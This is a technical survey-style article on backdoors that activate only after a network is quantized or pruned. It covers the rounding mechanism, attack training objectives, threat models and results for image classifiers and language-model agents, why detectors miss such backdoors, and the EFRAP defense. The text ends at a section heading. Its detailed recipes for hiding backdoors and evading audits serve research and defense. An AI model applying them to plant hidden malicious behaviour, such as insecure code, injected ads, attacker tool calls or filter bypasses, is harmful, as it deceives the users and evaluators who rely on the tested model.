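# Backdoors that activate only after quantization, pruning or other compression

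## How models are compressed and what a backdoor is

A compression-activated backdoor is malicious behavior that an attacker hides in a neural network's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. The behavior stays inactive in the weights the attacker releases and appears once somebody compresses them to reduce the memory or computation the network needs. Such attacks are possible because people often test a different version of the model from the one they use. Developers usually evaluate a full-precision checkpoint, which stores the released weights as 32-bit or 16-bit floating-point values. The deployed model, meaning the exact weights, number format, software and hardware that serve users, may store the same weights in 8 or 4 bits each. An attacker who knows how the conversion works can design the checkpoint so that converting it activates the backdoor.

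This mismatch is routine for users of open models. Many people run language models on their own computers with Ollama, a program that downloads ready-converted files from a registry. These files are conversions of the models that developers evaluated, and Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, found no record of a functional test in the registry's pages or in the metadata of the files examined. The conversions also often come from third parties. *EvoCache* (2026) examined who publishes files in GGUF, the format Ollama uses, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It found that at least two independent publishers offered a version of 61 of the 100 most-downloaded language models. When several publishers offered the same model at the same setting, they shared no byte-identical file in 98.1% of cases. Their files may still contain the same weights and differ only in metadata, but users can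 rarely use a checksum to confirm that one publisher's copy matches a copy somebody else has tested.

Hosted services also vary in the precision of the weights they serve. *API-TAIL* (2026), a study by TokenRhythm Technologies of two open models sold through the marketplace OpenRouter, found that some providers advertised 16-bit or 8-bit weights, some served 4-bit weights, and some stated no precision. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "validation-deployment gap" for cases where someone evaluates the full-precision checkpoint, then compresses it without repeating the evaluation.

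### Rounding and the choice of step

Quantization stores weights as a small set of values, usually 8 or 4 bits each, to save memory. Eight bits allow 256 values and four bits allow 16. A model with seven billion weights takes about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits and about 3.5 at 4 bits, which brings it within reach of an ordinary laptop. The simplest version, uniform quantization, spaces the allowed values evenly:

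Q(w) = s · round(w/s)

Here w is the original weight and s is the step, the distance between neighboring allowed values. With a step of 0.1, a weight of 0.27 is 2.7 steps, which rounds to 3 and gives 0.3. A weight of 0.34 is 3.4 steps and also gives 0.3, while 0.36 is 3.6 steps and gives 0.4. Rounding therefore makes 0.27 and 0.34 identical but puts 0.34 and 0.36, which started much closer together, a full step apart.

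In this example, all the weights between 0.25 and 0.35 become 0.3, and that range is the rounding interval. Anyone can move a weight within its rounding interval without changing the quantized model, but doing so changes the full-precision checkpoint and can change its behavior. Dardini and colleagues prove this in a few lines. They fix an input and pick a weight that influences the output and whose rounding interval has nonzero width. Moving that weight from one end of the interval to the other changes the full-precision output while leaving the quantized model the same.

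The effect is tiny for one weight, but a language model has billions of weights, each with its own interval. Together the intervals form a box with billions of dimensions, and every checkpoint in the box quantizes to the same model. An attacker therefore wants a box that quantizes to a malicious model but also contains a checkpoint that behaves well. The proof does not establish that such a checkpoint exists for any given attack. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) concede that the intervals are not guaranteed to be wide enough, and they rely on experiments in which the search for one succeeded.

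The step is calculated from the weights. In the common procedure that Egashira and colleagues describe, software splits the weights into blocks and finds the largest absolute value in each block. It divides every weight in the block by that value, which brings them all between −1 and 1, and rounds each result to the nearest entry in a fixed list. If the list is evenly spaced, this is equivalent to the formula above. For instance, if a 4-bit scheme uses the whole numbers from −7 to 7 and the largest absolute value in the block is 0.7, the step is 0.7/7, or 0.1, as in the example.

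Adding a weight of 1.4 to the same block doubles the step to 0.2, so 0.27 rounds to 0.2, while 0.34 and 0.36 both round to 0.4. Because the largest weight in a block affects how the other weights round, an attacker who wants to preserve a particular rounding has to keep that weight fixed in each block, as Egashira and colleagues do.

### The formats a user meets

A handful of families account for most of what users download or switch on:

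- INT8 stores weights as 8-bit whole numbers; the popular version LLM.int8() keeps unusually large values in 16 bits.
- NF4 offers 16 values, spaced to suit weights that follow a bell curve and so packed more tightly near zero.
- FP4 also offers 16 values, with the uneven spacing of very short floating-point numbers.
- GGUF is the single-file format of llama.cpp, the engine on which Ollama runs; its widely used "k-quant" types store weights in roughly 2 to 6 bits and fit the scale to each small group of weights.
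- GPTQ runs sample data through the model and adjusts the remaining weights to make up for rounding errors.
- AWQ uses sample data to find the weights that matter most to the output and rescales them before rounding.

INT8, NF4 and FP4 are data-free quantization methods, which round each weight by a fixed rule. GPTQ and AWQ are calibrated quantization methods, which use sample data to help choose the scales or the roundings. GGUF k-quants fit neither group exactly, because they search for a good scale but need no sample data.

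The distinction affects who converts the model. Data-free methods take so little computing that users apply them while loading a model. *AGENTQ* (Liu and Yan, 2026) describes quantized loading in current software as a matter of setting one flag. Methods that search or calibrate take more computing, so one party usually converts the model once and shares the result. Early attacks worked only on methods with fixed rules. Later work extended them to GGUF k-quants, and *Widening the Gap* then extended them to GPTQ and AWQ.

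Users settle on 8 or 4 bits because the loss of quality is usually small. In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested the language model Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions and found that accuracy declined gradually from 16 bits to 4, then fell to zero at 2. When the 4-bit model got an answer wrong, the right one was typically still among its top few candidates. Similarly, 7 of the 305 files in Patodiya's census of the Ollama registry were non-functional, and all 7 were low-bit versions of small models. Attackers therefore have the most reason to target 8 and 4 bits, where users also have the least reason to suspect that anything about the model has changed.

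Pruning, a different kind of compression, sets weights judged unimportant to zero so that software can skip them or store them compactly. The simplest criterion is size. A tool that removed every weight smaller than 0.3 in absolute value would turn 0.27 into 0 and leave 0.34 and 0.36 unchanged. Many different checkpoints can again become the same compressed model, because pruning discards the original values of the weights it removes. An attacker who can predict which weights will be removed can exploit this.

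### Backdoors, with and without an input trigger

A backdoor is hidden behavior that an attacker plants in a model and that stays inactive until a chosen condition holds. In the classic case, the condition is an input trigger, a pattern or phrase in the input that activates the backdoor, such as a small patch in the corner of an image or a rare word in a prompt. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *backdoor poisoning attack* as one that makes a model perform behavior of the adversary's choosing on inputs that follow a particular pattern. This definition is too narrow for the attacks described here, some of which need no pattern in the input. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab et al., 2025) counts these as backdoors too, on the grounds that quantizing the model acts as the trigger. A quantization-conditioned backdoor is therefore inactive in the full-precision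 checkpoint and becomes active once somebody quantizes the model.

Some quantization-conditioned backdoors also require an input trigger. Liu and Yan attack an agent, a language model that calls software tools on a user's behalf. Once quantized, their agent makes the attacker's chosen tool call when a designated trigger appears in its input and otherwise works normally. The 2024 attack by Egashira and colleagues needs only quantization. After the user quantizes the model, it responds to ordinary requests with malicious behavior, such as advertising a brand or writing insecure code.

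In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tie the behavior to a topic instead of a phrase. In one case, after a content filter's base model is quantized, the filter lets through requests about a restricted category, such as controlled substances, and handles other requests correctly.

A backdoor without an input trigger reaches every user of the quantized model, but anyone who runs a relevant test on the deployed model has a good chance of seeing it. A secret trigger hides the backdoor even from that test, unless the tester happens to include the trigger. However, the attacker then has to get the trigger into the model's input.

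Researchers measure the result as an attack success rate, the share of targeted inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Papers calculate this rate differently. *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026) excludes inputs on which the model already gave the attacker's preferred answer without the trigger, such as an image that a filter wrongly passed, because the trigger did not cause those answers. When an attack has no trigger, the useful comparison is with the rate in the full-precision checkpoint or in an unattacked model, because ordinary models also write some insecure code and refuse some harmless requests.

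A successful quantization-conditioned backdoor has to meet four requirements at once. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (Yang, Tsai and Yu, 2026) writes them as a single equation, which amounts to the grid below. W is the full-precision weights, Q(W) the quantized weights, y the correct answer and y_t the attacker's answer.

| | Clean input | Targeted input |
|---|---|---|
| Before compression (W) | y | y |
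| After compression (Q(W)) | y | y_t |

The model misbehaves in only one of four cases: on targeted inputs after compression. Its normal behavior in the other three keeps the attack hidden. Correct answers on clean inputs before compression give the checkpoint good benchmark scores. Correct answers on targeted inputs before compression defeat tools that check the full-precision weights for backdoors, as most such tools do. The model must also behave normally on clean inputs after compression, because users would discard a model that stopped working. Earlier methods failed this last requirement when Liu and Yan applied them directly to agents. The malicious signal survived quantization, but the models could no longer produce valid tool calls, so nothing harmful would have executed.

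For attacks without an input trigger, the clean column measures utility, meaning performance on ordinary tasks such as the MMLU knowledge test. The targeted column can cover nearly everything a user asks. *ReQOR* (2026) lists three behaviors of interest in language models: inserting content the attacker chose, refusing harmless requests, and complying with harmful requests that the full-precision checkpoint refuses.

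### What the attacker controls

Most of this literature shares one threat model, a statement of what each side can know and do. The attacker takes a capable pretrained model, alters its weights and publishes the full-precision checkpoint on a public hub such as Hugging Face. The attacker can read the source code of the common compression tools and compute in advance how they will round each weight, but has no control over what happens after publication. For agents, Liu and Yan specify that the attacker cannot change the victim's software, quantization library or system prompt, see the victim's queries, or edit the model once it is public. The user decides whether to quantize and in which format, so attackers target popular formats, often several at once.

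The most debatable part is how much the attacker knows about the choice of format. Dardini and colleagues distinguish an outsider, who can only guess at common defaults, from an insider at a vendor or integrator, who knows the format in advance. A success rate measured on the format the attacker prepared for applies to the insider. An outsider's success depends on how well the backdoor carries over to other formats.

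The attacker also depends on nobody repeating the safety tests after compression. Dardini and colleagues present this as a condition of their attack and do not assume that every organization skips those tests. Egashira and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that the person who quantizes a model into a GGUF file is often a third party acting in good faith, so that person's honesty does not prevent the attack. Tampering with the quantization tool is a separate attack, and defenses built for poisoned checkpoints do not address it.

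The defender in *ReQOR* has the full-precision checkpoint, a locally quantized copy and a small set of harmless sample inputs, but does not know whether the model is compromised. Many real defenders have less to work with. Someone who downloads a ready-made 4-bit file, for example, may have nothing to compare it with.

An ordinary backdoor needs none of this preparation, because it is already active in the full-precision checkpoint. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) compares an ordinary backdoor with a quantization-activated one on AlexNet, a small image classifier. At 32 bits, both networks classified clean images with roughly 83% accuracy, and the ordinary backdoor had an attack success rate of 94.9%. At 8 bits, the attack success rate exceeded 90% for both networks. Compression does not reliably remove backdoors from larger models either. In tests on backdoored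 vision-language models, which take both images and text, Dabholkar and colleagues found that quantization either left the backdoor working or ruined the model's ordinary answers.

An ordinary backdoor already works before compression, so an audit of the full-precision model can catch it if the auditor finds the trigger. Liu and Yan go too far when they write that any full-precision audit will catch it. A model with a quantization-conditioned backdoor, by contrast, gives the correct answer at full precision even when the auditor knows and uses the trigger.

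## Image classifiers that turn malicious when quantized

Four research groups showed in 2021 that an attacker can build an image classifier that turns malicious when quantized. Tian, Suya and colleagues (2021) published the first attack in April, in *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts*, using both pruning and quantization. The other three concentrated on quantization. Image classifiers were an obvious place to start because developers were already converting them to 8 bits to run on phones and on small chips that often cannot do floating-point arithmetic.

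In *Qu-ANTI-zation*, Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021) first asked how far an attacker can widen the difference between a network's behavior before and after quantization. Some difference exists even when no one trains for it. In 40 trials that added random noise to AlexNet's weights, quantization lowered accuracy by 0 to 13 percentage points. In 40 AlexNets with an ordinary backdoor, quantization changed the attack success rate by about 10 points on average. These differences are far too small to hide a backdoor, so an attacker has to train the network to produce a larger one.

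### The training objective

Hong and colleagues adapted quantization-aware training, which developers use to make networks tolerate low precision. At each training step, the software rounds a copy of the weights, runs the copy on some images, and adjusts the original weights to reduce the copy's errors. The slope of the rounding function is zero almost everywhere, so it can't show which way to adjust a weight. The software therefore calculates the adjustment as if the rounding step were absent.

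The attack keeps this procedure and changes the goal. For a backdoor, Hong and colleagues retrain a normal network to minimize

L(f(x), y) + λ · Σ_b [ α · L(f(x_t), y) + β · L(Q_b(x_t), y_t) ]

Here f is the floating-point network and Q_b is a simulated copy quantized to b bits. An ordinary image is x and its correct label is y, while x_t is an image with the trigger and y_t is the class the attacker wants. L is the cross-entropy loss, which approaches zero as the network becomes confident of the given label. The constants λ, α and β set the balance between the terms, and the sum covers several bit widths so that one checkpoint works for all of them. Each term has its own job:

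- L(f(x), y) keeps the floating-point network accurate on ordinary images.
- L(f(x_t), y) keeps the floating-point network correct on images with the trigger, so the trigger has no effect before quantization.
- L(Q_b(x_t), y_t) makes each quantized copy assign images with the trigger to the attacker's class.

The two trigger terms require different outputs for the same images. Training can satisfy both only by moving the weights to values where rounding changes the network's output on images with the trigger.

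The formula has no term for ordinary images after quantization. The attack relies on rounding being mild enough to preserve normal accuracy without one.

### From lost accuracy to a working backdoor

Hong and colleagues tested three attack goals on two datasets of small images, CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes). They used four standard networks, AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet18 and MobileNetV2.

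The crudest attack aimed for a general loss of accuracy. It replaced the trigger terms with one that pushed the error of the quantized copies up to a fixed high level. The attacked ResNet18 classified 93.2% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly in floating point but only 10.0% at 8 bits, which is no better than guessing. An unattacked ResNet18 scored 93.6% at both precisions. On Tiny ImageNet, the attacked network fell from 56.8% to 8.9%. Even the small rounding errors of 8-bit quantization can therefore ruin a network trained to fail under them, although anyone who measures accuracy after quantizing will notice.

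Targeted misclassification is harder to spot. In one version, the quantized network fails on a single class. At 8 bits, MobileNetV2 misclassified every CIFAR-10 test image in the chosen class and still got 91.1% of the others right. The effect was weaker on Tiny ImageNet, where two of the four networks did no worse on the chosen class at 8 bits than in floating point. In another version, the attacker picks one image and the wrong label the quantized network should give it. In ten trials per network at 8 bits, the attack succeeded ten times on VGG16, nine times on ResNet18 and once on MobileNetV2. At 4 bits it succeeded every time on all three, but ResNet18's general accuracy fell to 10.9%.

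The backdoor used a small white square in the bottom right corner of the image as its input trigger. As a control, Hong and colleagues trained the same networks with an ordinary backdoor. The attack success rates on CIFAR-10 were:

| Network | Type of backdoor | 32-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Ordinary | 98.5% | 98.7% | 12.2% |
| AlexNet | Quantization-conditioned | 9.6% | 95.9% | 94.2% |
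| VGG16 | Ordinary | 96.2% | 96.1% | 88.3% |
| VGG16 | Quantization-conditioned | 29.3% | 30.8% | 96.2% |
| ResNet18 | Ordinary | 98.3% | 97.5% | 34.9% |
| ResNet18 | Quantization-conditioned | 11.3% | 99.2% | 100% |
| MobileNetV2 | Ordinary | 97.7% | 99.5% | 94.3% |
| MobileNetV2 | Quantization-conditioned | 9.2% | 96.6% | 99.9% |

The quantization-conditioned backdoor succeeded 9–29% of the time in floating point. At 4 bits it succeeded 96–100% of the time on three networks and 94% on AlexNet. The ordinary backdoor was active in every network at 32 and 8 bits. Hong and colleagues describe it as consistent across precisions, but it largely failed on AlexNet and ResNet18 at 4 bits, where rounding is coarse enough to damage a backdoor that wasn't trained to withstand it.

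The floating-point rates of 9–11% probably don't reflect backdoor activity. Hong and colleagues appear to count every triggered image that the network assigns to the target class, including the tenth of CIFAR-10 images that belong there. The Tiny ImageNet results fit this reading. That dataset has 200 classes, so a network without a backdoor should score about 0.5%, and three of the four networks scored 0.4% or 0.5% in floating point. *Nearest Is Not Dearest* (2024), which introduced a defense called EFRAP, reran the attack on ResNet18 and measured 2.2% in floating point, against 0.4% for a clean network. VGG16 is the exception, because its backdoor was partly active in floating point on CIFAR-10, and 8-bit quantization hardly changed it.

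A user choosing between 4-bit models by their accuracy on clean images would have picked the backdoored one. At 4 bits, the backdoored ResNet18 classified 88.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 84.7% for an unattacked one. For MobileNetV2, the figures were 79.8% and 66.8%. Training with simulated rounding probably made the attacked networks better at tolerating it.

### Other quantization schemes and retraining

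An attacker who guesses the bit width correctly may still get the step wrong, and then the weights don't round as planned. Some software uses one step for a whole layer, and some calculates a separate step for each channel, meaning each of the layer's filters. Hong and colleagues tested both choices with the attack on general accuracy. When they trained ResNet18 to fail with one step per layer, its accuracy at 8 bits was 10.0% with that scheme but 93.2% with separate steps, so the attack had no effect on users who chose separate steps.

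Training against separate steps worked much better, reducing ResNet18's accuracy to 10.2% under either scheme at 8 bits. PyTorch and TensorFlow, the two main neural network libraries, used separate steps by default, so an attacker had good reason to train against them. The attack transferred less reliably at lower precision. At 4 bits with one step per layer, the same ResNet18 still classified 51.6% of images correctly.

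Hong and colleagues also tested methods designed to reduce quantization error. Under OCS, which splits up unusually large weights, the backdoor in ResNet18 still worked more than 99% of the time at 8 bits. The paper gives conflicting results for two other methods. In the main text, the backdoor's success rate is 99.4% under ACIQ and about 25% under OMSE, but in the appendix it is 12.0% under ACIQ and 97.7% under OMSE. One of these methods apparently suppressed the backdoor, but it is unclear which. A method based on the Hessian, which measures how sharply the loss changes as the weights move, gave no protection against the attack that lowers overall accuracy. The quantized network's accuracy was 9% at 4 bits, although the paper's introduction describes this method as somewhat resilient.

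Retraining was the most effective remedy in these experiments. Fine-tuning every layer of ResNet18 on a small part of the training data reduced the backdoor's success rate to 11.0% at 8 bits and 10.3% at 4 bits, about the level expected without a backdoor. Fine-tuning also restored 8-bit performance after the attack on general accuracy. Hong and colleagues suggest that the attack leaves the weights in an unstable region and that fine-tuning moves them out of it.

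Retraining only the last layer did not remove the attack. The researchers took a ResNet18 that the accuracy attack had compromised on Tiny ImageNet and retrained its final layer for CIFAR-10, as a developer might when adapting a downloaded model. The new classifier scored about 74% in floating point and 20–24% after quantization. Full retraining needs data and computing power that many people who download models lack, and it may be unreliable even for those who have them. *Nearest Is Not Dearest* tested five standard repair methods, including fine-tuning on 5% of the clean data, on the 2021 backdoors and found them much less effective than against ordinary backdoors.

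An attacker can plant this kind of backdoor without being the model's publisher. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model and send only their weight updates to a central server. Hong and colleagues simulated 100 participants, 5 of them malicious. Over 350 rounds, the backdoor's success rate rose from 20% to 81% in the 4-bit version of the shared model but stayed below 20% in the floating-point version. Huynh, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Quantization Backdoor Attack*, later planted a quantization-conditioned backdoor only by contributing poisoned training data, with no knowledge of the victim's model.

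### The attack on TensorFlow Lite and PyTorch Mobile

Ma, Qiu and colleagues targeted converters that app developers were using in *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021). TensorFlow Lite, Google's software for running models on small devices, had reached more than 4 billion mobile devices by 2020. Facebook's PyTorch Mobile was still in beta. The attacker tampers only with the checkpoint that the developer feeds into an unmodified converter.

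Ma and colleagues first tried to train for everything at once, with an objective close to that of Hong and colleagues. Accuracy and attack success both fluctuated severely, because the terms conflict. They then split the work into two steps:

1. They train a full-precision network with an ordinary, active backdoor. Its quantized version inherits the backdoor.
2. They retrain the full-precision network to give correct answers on images with the trigger, while restricting how far each weight can move so that the quantized version stays the same.

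To keep the weights within their rounding intervals during the second stage, Ma and colleagues fix the size of the quantization step and let each weight move by at most half a step. This limit does not guarantee that a weight keeps its rounded value, since one that starts at 3.3 steps could reach 3.8 and round to 4 instead of 3. An extra penalty discourages such changes.

The main practical obstacle was speed. The attack has to evaluate the quantized network repeatedly, and TensorFlow Lite's integer arithmetic took about 6 seconds per image on an ordinary PC, or about 83 hours for one pass through the training images. Ma and colleagues wrote an emulator that reproduced the integer results in floating point and cut the time per pass to about two minutes. A defender who wants to examine the quantized model on a PC faces the same obstacle.

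Ma and colleagues tested three networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. In all nine combinations, the trigger worked on 0.2–1.0% of images at full precision and on 98.8–100% after TensorFlow Lite converted the network to 8 bits. Clean accuracy stayed close to that of unattacked networks. They tried PyTorch Mobile only with VGG16 on CIFAR-10, where the attack success rate rose from 0.7% to 99.5% with either of the converter's two settings. These rates are more consistent than those of Hong and colleagues. Ma and colleagues single out Hong's VGG16 backdoor, whose success rate stayed near 31% at 8 bits.

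The developer's other choices had little effect on the attack. TensorFlow Lite can use sample images to set the range of the network's intermediate values. The attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier succeeded every time even when those samples were traffic signs. It also worked in two other TensorFlow Lite modes without retraining. All these modes round the weights in the same way, and the backdoor depends only on the weights.

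*Nearest Is Not Dearest* reproduced the attack, but the published procedure gave its ResNet18 only 86.4% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, low enough to put off a user. Longer training in the first step raised clean accuracy to 93.0%, and the backdoor then worked 97.4% of the time after quantization to 8 bits.

Ma and colleagues reported the attack to Google and say the TensorFlow Lite team confirmed that changes to the converter could not prevent it, because the weakness comes from post-training quantization in general. Ma and colleagues recommend adding a little random noise to the weights before quantizing. This shifts some quantized values by one, for example from 54 to 53 or 55, and in their tests it disrupted the backdoor with little loss of accuracy. Slightly stronger noise brought the backdoor back by undoing the retraining that had hidden it, and a user who does not know the trigger would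 struggle to choose the right amount. Random noise did little against the backdoor of Hong and colleagues, which still worked about 98% of the time at 8 bits.

*Understanding the Threats of Trojaned Quantized Neural Network in Model Supply Chains* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) described the fourth attack of 2021, which threatens people who download networks that somebody else has quantized. The backdoor did nothing in the full-precision network but succeeded nearly 100% of the time after normal quantization. Pan, Zhang and colleagues warned that users had almost no way to check whether a quantized network was faithful to its original. They added that the inactive full-precision checkpoint protects the attacker, because victims who trace the problem back to it will find nothing to blame on the provider.

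### Why backdoor detectors find nothing

Many detectors try to reconstruct the trigger. Neural Cleanse, one of the best known, takes each class in turn and searches for the smallest patch that makes the network assign any image to that class. This patch is fairly large for every class in a clean network, because it has to outweigh whatever the image shows, but if a backdoor is active, a patch about the size of the trigger is enough for the attacker's class. Neural Cleanse compares the patch sizes and reports a backdoor if one is abnormally small, with an anomaly index above 2.

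The search adjusts the patch in small steps that move the network's output toward the class under test. It can find the trigger only if the network responds to it. In a quantization-conditioned backdoor, the attacker has trained that response out of the full-precision checkpoint. The attacker's class therefore needs as large a patch as the others, and the search ends on an arbitrary pattern.

Ma and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on their nine full-precision checkpoints, and eight scored below 2, the threshold for flagging a backdoor. The ninth scored 56.9, but Neural Cleanse identified the wrong target classes and reconstructed the wrong trigger. After quantization, four of the nine networks scored above 2. Some of the five misses reflect the tool's unreliability, since it also missed ordinary backdoors in some full-precision networks.

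The detector STRIP blends each incoming image with others and checks whether the prediction stays the same, as it tends to when a trigger controls it. In the full-precision checkpoint, predictions for triggered images varied as much as those for clean ones. After quantization, predictions for triggered images stayed fixed, so STRIP could distinguish them from clean images. The detectors ABS and MNTD also found nothing in the full-precision checkpoints, but this is weak evidence because they missed the active backdoor in the quantized networks too.

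Hong and colleagues found that inspecting the weights directly did little to reveal their backdoor, which left the overall distribution of weights almost unchanged. A defender could also measure how sensitive a network is to small weight changes. The attack on general accuracy often made networks far more sensitive, but the backdoor sometimes made networks less sensitive than clean ones.

Detectors can also miss a backdoor when run on the quantized model. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) gave two image classifiers an ordinary backdoor. Neural Cleanse detected it in both 32-bit models but in neither INT8 copy, even though the backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time in those copies. In the 32-bit CIFAR-10 model, the patch for the attacker's class had a size of 215.6, while the median across classes was 282.1. In the INT8 copy, the patches for all classes had a size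 of 27.9, so none stood out.

Pandey and Ye attribute this to the coarseness of quantized weights, but Neural Cleanse still caught the backdoor in their 4-bit traffic-sign classifier, whose weights were coarser than INT8 weights. The integer software may have been the obstacle instead, because they ran the INT8 models in integer arithmetic and the 4-bit models in floating-point arithmetic. *Nearest Is Not Dearest* also reports that quantized models pass gradients poorly, and Neural Cleanse needs gradients to adjust its patch. A tester could load the rounded weights into a floating-point network and search there, but Ma and colleagues note that TensorFlow Lite had no tool for this.

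An attacker can also choose a backdoor that these detectors would miss at any precision. Ma and colleagues built one whose trigger works only on images from certain classes, which breaks the assumption behind Neural Cleanse and STRIP that a trigger works on any image. After quantization, the backdoor succeeded 97.5% of the time, and all four detectors missed it in both the full-precision and the quantized network.

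## Defenses for image classifiers that change the rounding

The 2021 attackers all chose their weights assuming that the user's software would round each one to the nearest allowed value. EFRAP, the defense from *Nearest Is Not Dearest*, breaks this assumption by rounding some weights the other way. A second defense, also from 2024 and developed in part by three of EFRAP's inventors, adjusts the quantized network until each layer produces nearly the same output as in the full-precision checkpoint. Neither defense requires knowing the trigger or the attacker's target class.

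### Rounding a weight the other way

Every weight lies between two allowed values, so rounding amounts to a choice between them:

Q(w) = s · (⌊w/s⌋ + r), where r is 0 or 1

Here s is the step and ⌊w/s⌋ is w/s rounded down. Setting r to 0 picks the lower value and setting it to 1 picks the upper one. Nearest rounding picks whichever is closer to w. With a step of 0.1, it rounds a weight of 0.34 to 0.3, an error of 0.04. Rounding up to 0.4 instead gives an error of 0.06, which is only slightly larger, but it puts the quantized weight a full step away from where the attacker planned.

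Flipping a rounding always moves the quantized weight by one step, s, but the added rounding error varies. If nearest rounding has an error of e, the flipped rounding has an error of s − e, so the flip adds s − 2e. Weights near the midpoint between two allowed values can therefore be rounded either way with almost no added error. With a step of 0.1, a weight of 0.301 is a poor candidate for flipping, because its error would rise from 0.001 to 0.099.

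EFRAP targets weights with large rounding errors for another reason as well. The attacker hides the backdoor in the differences between the original weights and the rounded ones, and larger differences leave more room to hide it. The EFRAP paper reports a test on three ResNet18 networks carrying the backdoor of Ma and colleagues. Flipping the 10% of roundings with the largest errors reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero, while flipping those with the smallest errors was less effective. Since every flip moves a weight by the same amount, the comparison is reasonable evidence that the large-error weights matter more to the backdoor.

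### The two objectives of EFRAP

Flipping the largest errors indiscriminately made 4-bit networks erratic and sometimes much less accurate. EFRAP therefore learns a rounding direction for each weight, one layer at a time, by minimizing the sum of two main terms:

L_F = Σ e · D(r̂, 1 − r)

L_A = (Wx − Q(W)x)²

In the first term, r is the direction nearest rounding would choose, r̂ is the direction EFRAP learns, and D is a cross-entropy penalty that grows as r̂ departs from the flipped direction. Multiplying by e strengthens this penalty where the rounding error is large. In the second term, W is the layer's weights and x is the layer's input when the network processes a clean image. This term penalizes any change in the layer's output.

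Suppose a neuron adds two inputs, both equal to 1, with weights of 0.34 each. Its full-precision output is 0.68. Rounding to the nearest tenth changes both weights to 0.3 and the output to 0.6. Flipping one weight to 0.4 gives 0.7, which is closer to the original, but flipping both gives 0.8, which is further away. The second term thus favors combinations of flips whose errors cancel out.

The method requires no labels. A trained network is near a minimum of its loss, where small weight changes have almost no first-order effect on the loss. The squared change in each layer's output approximates the remaining second-order effect. Other researchers had already used this approximation to make quantized networks more accurate.

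Against the 4-bit attack of Ma and colleagues, EFRAP's flipping term alone cut the attack success rate from 96.7% to 5.7%, but it also cut clean accuracy from 81.3% to 51.5%. Adding the second term raised accuracy to 84.4% and lowered the attack success rate to 1.7%. The flipping term probably reduces accuracy because some weights serve both the backdoor and ordinary classification. At 8 bits, where each rounding step is much smaller, the flipping term alone lowered accuracy by only 2 points.

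The same tests give less support for emphasizing large errors. When the researchers did not weight the flips by error size, the 8-bit attack success rate was 3.0%, compared with 2.4% for the full method.

### How well EFRAP worked

The main experiments covered the attacks of Tian, Hong and Ma and their colleagues, at 8 and 4 bits, on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. EFRAP used 1% of the clean data, without labels. The ordinary backdoor defenses in the comparison had 5%, with labels, and repaired the full-precision checkpoint before quantization. The CIFAR-10 results for ResNet18 show clean accuracy first and attack success rate second:

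| Attack | Bits | No defense | Fine-tuning | EFRAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | 8 | 88.6% / 99.9% | 90.6% / 1.7% | 91.5% / 1.1% |
| Hong and colleagues | 8 | 91.7% / 99.2% | 93.9% / 3.1% | 93.3% / 1.0% |
| Ma and colleagues | 8 | 85.2% / 99.1% | 85.3% / 99.0% | 86.5% / 2.4% |
| Tian and colleagues | 4 | 90.3% / 99.5% | 89.5% / 8.3% | 90.9% / 2.8% |
| Hong and colleagues | 4 | 88.6% / 100% | 91.8% / 4.0% | 92.7% / 2.1% |
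| Ma and colleagues | 4 | 81.3% / 96.7% | 81.0% / 98.6% | 85.2% / 2.3% |

On Tiny ImageNet, EFRAP reduced attack success rates from 96–100% to 0.5–4.3%. It also reduced the success rate of Hong and colleagues' 4-bit attack to below 1.5% on AlexNet, VGG16 and MobileNetV2. Quantizing a ResNet18 with EFRAP took about seven minutes on one graphics card.

Fine-tuning removed Hong and colleagues' backdoor, as they had also found, but did nothing against Ma and colleagues' backdoor. The other four ordinary defenses were also unreliable. Neural attention distillation, which retrains the network to imitate a fine-tuned copy of itself, cut the success rate of Ma's attack at 8-bit precision to 6.6%, but clean accuracy fell to 39.7%. On Tiny ImageNet, each of the five ordinary defenses left the backdoor working more than a third of the time in at least one of the six settings.

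The researchers also reran OMSE and ACIQ, the two quantization methods on which Hong and colleagues had reported conflicting results. Neither method suppressed Hong's backdoor on CIFAR-10. At 8 bits, the backdoor still worked 94.0% of the time under OMSE and 97.9% under ACIQ.

EFRAP did worst against the version of Ma's attack with longer initial training. At 8 bits, the backdoor still worked 7.3% of the time after the defense, and clean accuracy dropped by 2 points. It is unclear how much of the backdoor survived, because *Nearest Is Not Dearest* gives the full-precision attack success rate for this network as 9.2% in one place and 3.2% in another.

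### Attackers who know about the flips

An attacker who knows about EFRAP can train a backdoor to survive flipped roundings. The researchers built a network whose backdoor, at 8 bits, worked 100% of the time under nearest rounding and 98.6% of the time with every rounding flipped. After EFRAP, it worked only 1.7% of the time. EFRAP flips between roughly 1% and 40% of the roundings in each layer, so the resulting pattern matches neither of the two the attacker prepared for.

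An attacker who knows about EFRAP could run it during training and plant the backdoor in its output. The researchers estimated that running EFRAP at every training step would take nearly 190 days on one graphics card, compared with 1.5 hours for the original attack. They tried a faster version that ran a shortened EFRAP every 50 steps, and another that flipped roundings at random. In both cases, either EFRAP still removed the backdoor or the network became useless, usually with clean accuracy below 20%. These failures are encouraging, but nobody ran the full attack, and a determined attacker could spread the 190 days of computation across many consumer cards.

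### Correcting each layer's output

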